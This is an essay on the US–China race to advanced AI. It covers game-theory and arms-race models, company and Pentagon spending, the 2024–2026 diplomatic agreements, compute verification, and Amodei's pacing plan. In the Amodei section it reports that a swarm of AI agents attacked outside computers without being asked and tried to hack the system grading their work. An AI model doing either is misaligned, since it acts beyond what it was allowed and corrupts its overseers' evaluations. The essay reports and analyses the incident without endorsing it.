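The United States still does better by racing if China races, but it now prefers to hold back if China does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one the two countries reach depends on trust. If q is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 3q − 2(1 − q) to the United States and racing is worth 2q, so restraint is better when q is above two-thirds. If the shared risk subtracted 5 points instead of 2, the threshold would fall to one-third.

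Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, a game in which each state does best if both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But the same power would make the system more destructive if its developers lost control of it, and a rival might attack to prevent its completion.

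Their own payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 12% chance that the other will. That probably makes restraint look easier than it is. In another case they describe, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States stopped, so it still races. Rendall and colleagues likewise think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

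Without the shared danger in the calculation, the race is a prisoner's dilemma again. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". In this model, a country that pauses for safety always loses ground. But the formula leaves out the harm from an AI disaster, so the conclusion that rivals will cut safety to the minimum is close to an assumption.

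In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work out when each game applies. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. If both states fear the catastrophe enough, each pauses for its own sake. If they fear it somewhat less, they are in a stag hunt, and if they fear it less still, they race. In another outcome, the leader pauses while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

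In the model, a forced race is most likely when the two states are nearly level. American and Chinese AI systems are only months apart, so if the model is right, there is little reason to expect restraint now. A wider gap, perhaps from strict chip controls, might make the leader more willing to pause, but it could also lead to the lopsided outcome.

Jervis noted that players in a prisoner's dilemma who expect to keep meeting indefinitely have reasons to cooperate that one-time players lack. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table and each country would respond to a breach by racing in every later round. Each then does at least as well by showing restraint as by racing, provided it values the next round at least half as much as the current one. Governments that believe AI has a finish line expect no rounds after it, so they lose this reason to cooperate. Whether a finish line exists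 therefore affects how governments should behave long before anyone reaches it.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Each of the two players makes only one choice, whereas a government can race in chips, hold back in autonomous weapons and change either policy later. The games also treat the United States as one player, although private companies develop its frontier models.

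### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist, described arms races with a pair of equations after the First World War:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is how quickly the first country's level is rising. The coefficient k measures how strongly that country reacts to its rival's arms, and a measures how much the cost of its own arms slows its buildup. The constant g is grievance, which pushes the country to arm regardless of how many arms its rival has. For the second country, l, b and h are the corresponding terms.

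*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. In the equations, x is therefore best read as the part of a country's AI spending that responds to the rivalry.

Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = 0.6 and g = 10. Their spending is then always equal, and it stops rising when x = 10 / (0.6 − k). If both start from zero, spending develops like this:

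| Reaction to the rival (k) | After 5 years | After 20 years | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 200 | None |

Raising k from 0.4 to 0.5 leaves spending with a limit, but raising it by the same amount again, to 0.6, removes that limit. In general, spending settles only if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the restraint from cost outweighs the reaction to the rival. The three cases look fairly similar in the first five years, so a few years of fast growth in AI spending cannot show whether the growth has a limit.

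Trade disputes would mainly raise g, since a tariff causes resentment whatever the other side spends on AI. Raising g from 10 to 12 moves the resting point from 50 to 60 if k is 0.4, and from 100 to 120 if k is 0.5. Grievance raises the resting point more when countries already fear each other, but it cannot by itself make a stable rivalry escalate without end. Export controls on chips are more dangerous in this respect. A country that cannot buy foreign chips has more reason to fear its rival's next advance, so the controls may raise k as well as g.

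A government eventually tires of buying missiles because they bring in no revenue, but customers pay to use data centres. If AI earns back much of its cost, then a, the restraint that cost puts on spending, is low, and even a moderate reaction to the rival could keep spending growing.

Richardson tested his model on the years before 1914. He subtracted each side's exports to the other from its defence budget, on the theory that trade offsets threat. The combined budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that the yearly increases lie very close to a straight line when plotted against the total. The line implies that k exceeded a by about 0.73, and that good will between the alliances could have offset about £195 million of arms. Less trade would have lowered that figure, so the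 race would have started sooner. But almost any steadily accelerating series would fit as well, because there are only four data points and the line has two adjustable numbers.

Slow reactions can upset even a stable balance. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, calculate how old each side's information can be before spending starts to swing more and more widely. For the example above with k = 0.4, their formula puts the limit at about 1.6 years. A chip factory takes longer than that to build, so a government that plans factories around its rival's current output could easily overshoot.

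Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that the countries in Richardson's equations don't make choices but react to each other automatically. The equations also leave out safety, which is the main thing an AI developer can give up for speed.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competitors give up safety for speed. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Chance determines each team's capability, c, and the team chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

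The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Another number, μ, is the highest capability a team can have. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety, but if μ is small, a reckless team can beat a more capable one.

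The surprising result concerns information. With two teams, the winner's safety level and the resulting risk of disaster are as follows, where Δ is the difference in capability between the teams and safety cannot go above 1:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Risk if μ = 2, e = 1 | Risk if μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ / 2e | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | c / (1 + e) | 33% | 56% |
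| Both capabilities | Δ / e | 42% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rival has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would improve its odds only a little and would make the victories it would have had anyway more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more to gain from taking that risk.

When both capabilities are public, the follower can overtake only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is content to lose only if s is no greater than Δ / e, so the leader has to cut its safety to that level to avoid being overtaken. The smaller its lead, the fewer precautions it can take, and a leader that is barely ahead can take almost none.

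Knowing the rival's position can lower risk. At the lower enmity in the last column, two teams that know both capabilities are safer than two that know only their own. Knowing only their own is dangerous when both teams are weak, while knowing both is dangerous when the teams are close in capability, so which is safer depends on which situation is more likely.

The risk also depends on the number of teams. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that know nothing take full precautions, but five such teams run a 60% risk of disaster. This is a reason to worry about competition within countries as well as between them, since the United States alone has at least five companies trying to build frontier models.

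### When a small lead is not enough

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, which suits a race with no luck in it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a probability. If two states' scores are kᵢ and kⱼ, state i wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))

where e is the mathematical constant and m is decisiveness, or how reliably a lead produces victory. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 60.

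Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the plotted case, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, openness mainly reduces competition by showing states when their capabilities are far apart.

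American and Chinese developers are close to the case in which capabilities are public, since outsiders can test most of their models within days of release, though not those kept for internal use. Published comparisons that show a gap of a few months could encourage developers to cut corners if a lead that small would be decisive. Otherwise, they are more likely to calm people who fear a much larger gap.

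Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Public information** | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal in the hope that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed the country was far behind, and the United States hurried to build missiles. By 1961 Washington had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but the programme that the mistake had helped to start continued, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Because the theory is supported by only one chosen example per cell, the examples illustrate it but do not test it.

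Other work focuses more on the state that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a follower takes dangerous shortcuts mainly when it is close to the leader and the rivals are highly adversarial. People seem to behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to what their opponent had done before. This is modest evidence about states, because players in an experiment don't have ministries, budgets or a public to answer to.

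### A race between companies

The racers in these models need not be governments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to three companies competing for a commercial prize. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate the engineering work of building AI to one that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race. A common limit on how much computing power they may devote to research would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

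The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adds an explanation of why companies would go so fast. Each company bears only part of the danger it creates and prefers money sooner rather than later. By his calculation, these two factors explain only about 9% of a company's reluctance to accept another month's delay. He attributes the rest to competition for the market.

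That share is less certain than it sounds, because Gan set the strength of commercial competition at whatever level would make companies put half their computing power into research. Competition therefore accounts for whatever the other motives don't explain. His calculation shows that commerce could produce a dangerous race without national rivalry, but he does not compare the two.

His estimate of what a slower pace would achieve also assumes that safety research progresses steadily over time, so delay makes each later system safer. Supporters of racing dispute this, arguing that researchers may need more powerful models to study or to help with the work, in which case slowing AI would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument but reject the case for racing.

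Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. A domestic rule that limited speed would end the race among American companies but not their race with Chinese companies.

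### Where the money comes from

Company spending on AI in the United States far exceeds government spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. At Amazon, for example, only $51 billion of the $79 billion spent that quarter went to the cloud business.

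The Pentagon has asked Congress for $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in fiscal 2027, DefenseScoop reports. The four companies spent that much about every two weeks. The Pentagon also wants $75 billion for drones and defences against them, including $54.6 billion for an autonomous warfare office that received $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Even if Congress approved all of this and all of it counted as AI, the total would be about a seventh of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

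Government spending is nevertheless growing quickly. A year earlier, the Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Rivalry with China is probably one reason for the growth, but when Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, presented the new request, he stressed how drones are changing the battlefield (DefenseScoop, 2026).

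The companies give commercial reasons. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. By Fitzgerald's count, neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence when presenting its results.

Executives would naturally talk about customers to shareholders, just as they talk about China to Congress, so their statements are weak evidence of why they are spending. Their companies' finances are better evidence. The companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) fell by 70% in a year, and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost about $500 billion in market value in one day after its results. Companies that keep spending under that pressure, when no government is making them, must expect very large profits or fear losing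 their existing business to each other.

The balance is harder to judge in China, where state funds and local governments invest alongside companies. Beijing refused Nvidia's H200 chips although Chinese companies wanted them, which suggests that rivalry with the United States influences chip investment more directly there.

### What a rival's advance has changed

If fear of China sets the pace of American AI development, a Chinese breakthrough should lead to bigger budgets, earlier releases or looser rules. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025 was the clearest test. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model, apparently at a much lower cost. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

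DeepSeek's release of R1 had little effect on budgets. Microsoft had already announced that it would spend $80 billion on data centres that fiscal year, and it kept to the plan. Meta announced spending of $60–65 billion four days after R1 came out and kept to that figure when the markets fell. OpenAI and its partners unveiled Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, the day after R1's release, so they must have planned it earlier. Investors at first thought that cheaper models might make all these data centres unnecessary.

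Release dates moved a little. Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, but it had promised that model for around the end of January before DeepSeek released R1. It also began showing users more of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did.

Kimi K3, which arrived in July 2026, had even less visible effect on spending. The four companies' combined forecast for the year was $720–745 billion that month and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its figure because suppliers delivered capacity late. The small change in the forecast is weak evidence of how the companies reacted, because companies already building as fast as they can cannot speed up in response to a shock.

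A rival company's advance can have a much stronger effect. Google had kept its chatbot technology from the public, partly because it worried about accuracy and its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February, one day before Microsoft presented an AI version of its search engine. No Chinese model has changed an American company's release decision as clearly as ChatGPT changed Google's.

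The best-known case on the Chinese side also began with a company, Google's London laboratory DeepMind. Its program AlphaGo beat the world's leading Go players in 2016 and 2017, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called this China's Sputnik moment. The State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017, two months after the last match. Officials must have begun drafting the plan before that match, but the 2016 victory could well have influenced them.

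The rivalry has changed rules more than budgets. After DeepSeek released R1, several governments banned its app from official devices. Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, although American officials had already considered doing so under Biden. Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained largely on foreign chips, added to the pressure for the remote-access rule of November 2026. These measures are meant to slow China down. They do not directly speed up American companies, but they may increase Chinese fear and so raise k in Richardson's terms.

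The rivalry also affects domestic regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice safety rules, and quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that the country was in such a race. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though supporters of the ban had said that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Trump returned to the idea of blocking state laws in an executive order that December.

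Commerce explains the pace of American companies' investment and the timing of their releases much better than fear of China does. Fear may matter more for governments, by discouraging them from slowing the companies down. That effect is hard to measure because there is no record of safety rules that nobody proposed.

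## Why the two governments have not agreed to limit AI development

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since 2024, covering accidents, cyberattacks and military decisions. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on how fast the two countries develop AI. They have never begun negotiating one, so it is a little misleading to blame the race on failed negotiation.

### Talks before 2026

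The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

Two months later China suspended separate talks on arms control and non-proliferation because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. Those talks had resumed only in November 2023, after a gap of nearly five years, and would have been a natural place to discuss how armed forces use AI around nuclear weapons.

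When Biden and Xi returned to that subject in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in similar words. The promise required little of either government, as neither had announced any plan to give AI that decision. They did not settle whether AI may sort warnings of an attack or recommend targets before a human decides.

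The Trump administration has been more hostile to international rules. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign a declaration on AI that China signed. In September 2025, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of these statements rules out a deal between the two countries alone.

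### What they agreed in 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributes some of the momentum to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. She writes that Chinese officials at first suspected hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools from China while Chinese telecoms networks and infrastructure remained exposed to them. This gave Beijing its own reason to want rules on cyberattacks and crisis communication, but no reason to want slower development. Lee adds that Chinese leaders also see AI agents as a chance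 to leapfrog ahead.

Quartz (2026) reported in July that Washington had put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the American side of the talks. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that trade negotiators had taken over AI from the diplomats and science officials who handled the Geneva round, because the negotiators already met often. It predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls as a result. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans had asked for the talks because they feared losing.

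At the Washington summit in September, the two governments set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News reported that the two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

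The channel could still be useful. If a group of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers without orders, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) sets this beside Trump's September remark that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

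Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second promise is weaker, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small skirmish. According to EconoTimes, China's Foreign Ministry said Xi had called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but its account described no specific safety mechanism.

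| Agreement | What the two sides promised | What they left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | How far AI may shape that decision |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Its agenda, members and dates |
| Washington, September 2026 | The Super Intelligence Dialogue | Whether it can negotiate rules or only discuss them |
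| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, according to Bessent | Human involvement in major military action | What "major" and "involvement" mean, and how anyone would check |

None of these agreements would slow AI developers down. The presidents also put off a decision on the tariff truce until their next meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the truce expires.

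### Keeping a lead and escaping second place

Any limit on AI development would favour one side, depending on the level at which it was set. The United States has about six times as much computing power as China, according to Rhodium Group's figures. Freezing both countries at their current levels would make that advantage permanent, so Beijing has reason to reject a freeze. If both instead accepted a ceiling at the level of the best American model, Chinese developers would probably reach it within a year and eliminate the American lead, which gives Washington reason to reject that option.

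Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said hackers were already using. Chinese officials have not explained publicly why they have proposed no limit. Given Xi's complaints about containment, they would probably see a treaty freezing AI development as another form of it.

Something similar happened with battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when Japan accepted three tons for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. Many Japanese naval officers found the ratio humiliating. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed two years later. But the treaty had restrained an expensive race for more than a decade, so an unequal limit can be worth having even if the weaker party eventually abandons it.

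The two governments might find it easier to forbid something neither can do yet, such as letting AI build its successors without human involvement. Such a ban would take no existing advantage from either side. It would still favour whoever was ahead when it took effect, though less obviously than a freeze on chips.

### Promises that bind nobody later

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Two states may know of a deal they both prefer to war but fail to make it because one will later have a reason to break it and no court can stop it.

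Suppose, for illustration, that China could secure 40% of whatever is in dispute by bargaining today, but only 10% once American AI had pulled far ahead. A confrontation now would inflict losses on China equivalent to 20%. Washington promises to keep China's share at 40% permanently, and both sides would be better off if China could rely on that promise. But a much stronger United States would have no reason to honour it. China therefore prefers a confrontation now, which would leave it with 20% (40 − 20), to the 10% it expects later.

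The same problem arises in reverse if American companies slow down. China might sincerely agree to slow down too while it is behind, but change its mind after catching up.

Each government has given the other reason to doubt that it would keep an agreement. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after a change of president, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Ng reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his assurance is a poor guarantee for a limit that would have to last for years.

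States can make an agreement to limit AI development more credible by ensuring that any breach would be slow and visible. If a country had to rebuild data centres before it could race again, its rival would have time to respond and less need to trust it. Credible commitment therefore depends partly on whether each state can verify the other's compliance.

### Taiwan and trade

Putting trade officials in charge of AI makes it easier to negotiate trade and AI together. A government that loses from a limit on AI could receive something else in return, such as lower tariffs. But when the talks are combined, a dispute over one subject can also disrupt talks on the other. A quarrel over minerals in January could easily end the AI dialogue too.

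Taiwan is harder to include in a deal because neither government treats it as an ordinary bargaining chip. The 2024 arms-control talks ended over weapons sales to the island, and a larger sale could end AI talks too. The White House's account of the Beijing summit did not mention Taiwan, although the island reportedly featured prominently in private discussions, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*.

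Taiwan also makes most of the chips that a limit on AI would cover. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS argues in the DigiChina forum that Trump cannot downgrade American support for the island without endangering America's AI plans. But Feifei Hung of the Asia Society thinks Washington has used arms sales and security commitments to bargain with Beijing in talks that exclude Taiwan. If she is right, a serious Chinese offer on AI might come with a demand about Taiwan.

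### How far compute could be monitored

An agreement that nobody can check may be worse than none. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Most proposals for verified limits on AI concentrate on compute because it is much harder to hide than code or ideas. Chips are physical objects, few factories make the best ones, and large clusters use a great deal of electricity.

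In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors could repeat small pieces of the run to check that they produced the same fingerprints. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that inspectors knew how many to look for.

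Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a developer uses a fraction f of its declared chips for forbidden work and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of a data centre's chips do not comply with the rules, checking 300 chips gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, almost regardless of the data centre's size. But this applies only to chips the inspectors know about.

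An undeclared cluster can be quite small. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, and developers typically get around 40% of the peak in training. On that assumption, and with Epoch AI's estimates of the operations needed for two models from late 2025, a hidden cluster would need roughly the following times:

| Hidden H200s | Power needed | Time to train Kimi K2 Thinking | Time to train GPT-5 |
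|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | 1.1–1.5 megawatts | 5 months | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 15–20 megawatts | 12 days | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 150–200 megawatts | 1 day | 3 weeks |

The first row is the number of chips that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies under November's remote-access rule. A site that size uses about as much power as a large office building. The largest cluster would be difficult to hide from satellites, but the middle one might pass for an ordinary data centre. The training times leave out the failed experiments that come before a successful run, and today's best models need more compute than either of these models did.

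Smuggling makes undeclared clusters a realistic worry. If 750,000 to a million restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, a cluster of 10,000 would use about 1% of them. Inspectors would lack records for far more chips than the cluster they were trying to find contained, even before counting Huawei's own chips.

Location checks could help with chips that governments can still trace. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is still in the region, but not what it is being used for.

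Some proposals are much stricter. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the number Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A hidden breach of limits this low would be unlikely to matter, but governments would have to track chips in almost every university and hospital that uses them for AI.

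Any fixed limit on compute also weakens over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could stay within the limit and do what once took nine times the permitted compute. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and the two governments would have to agree to each reduction.

Rules on how companies use their compute are harder to check than rules on how much they have. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project favours capping the compute that companies spend on AI research. To enforce such a cap, inspectors would have to distinguish research from customer work on the same machines. That would require access to trade secrets, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

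The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem for years by limiting only what satellites could count, such as missile silos. They did not accept extensive inspections inside each other's facilities until 1987. A first agreement on AI might likewise have to cover only what is easiest to monitor, the largest data centres. That would probably detect a secret project as large as today's leading ones, at least while such projects need tens of thousands of chips. It would miss smaller projects, and nobody knows whether those would be dangerous.

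### Amodei's plan to slow down

The most prominent proposal for a slower pace comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. As recently as January 2026, he thought slowing down was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). That September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had changed his mind because AI had started to speed up AI development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

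Under his three-step plan, each frontier company would first give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

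Until the third step, coordination with China, succeeds, Amodei wants any slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. Shultz (2026) quotes this condition in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei argues that if American companies slowed by more, Chinese projects could overtake them and later dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop unauthorised distillation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

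The connection between slowing America and slowing China follows from simple arithmetic. If American companies lead by L months and cut their pace to a fraction r of China's, China catches up after L / (1 − r) months. With a seven-month lead and half China's pace, that takes 14 months, during which the Americans make seven months' worth of progress and so gain seven months for safety work. A gentler slowdown takes longer to use up the lead but gains the same total, which cannot exceed L.

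Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put China only three to nine months behind. Without an agreement, the United States would have to extend its lead or slow China down to get that much time. Rhodium Group therefore treats the case for pacing AI development as a case for the strictest possible technology controls. This comparison may be slightly too pessimistic, since China's pace depends partly on American models.

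In his second essay, Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version. In Lifland's model, the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

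These figures largely rebut the objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) that slowing down helps Beijing, since most of the estimated delay would fit within the current American lead. They also strengthen the opposite criticism, that the proposed slowdown is too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the 14-day offer left him nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping.

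Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A pause might well be a more convincing signal than a speech, because the United States would be sacrificing progress. But arms-control talks usually take years, and the pause would use up the American lead in the meantime.

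Other critics object to who is making the proposal. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nobody should rely on the AI industry to police itself. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's second essay partly answers this criticism by calling for a law requiring evaluators. However, evaluators chosen by American companies or licensed by the US government would still not reassure the Chinese government.

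In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country might have better models and the other more robots and factories. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could prompt China to act against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still can. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and Amodei's plan offers no good solution to it. The lead is meant to give the United States time to be cautious, but the longer it is, the less China can trust what the United States will do with it.

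Shultz adds that Amodei gives no evidence for implying that Chinese developers ignore the risk of losing control of AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi has said several times, including at the Washington summit, that humans must keep control of the technology. Such statements are easy to make, and they do not show how carefully Chinese laboratories test their models. But Amodei's argument for a limited slowdown requires only that China would keep developing AI, whether or not its developers are careless.

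### Chip controls as an obstacle and as leverage

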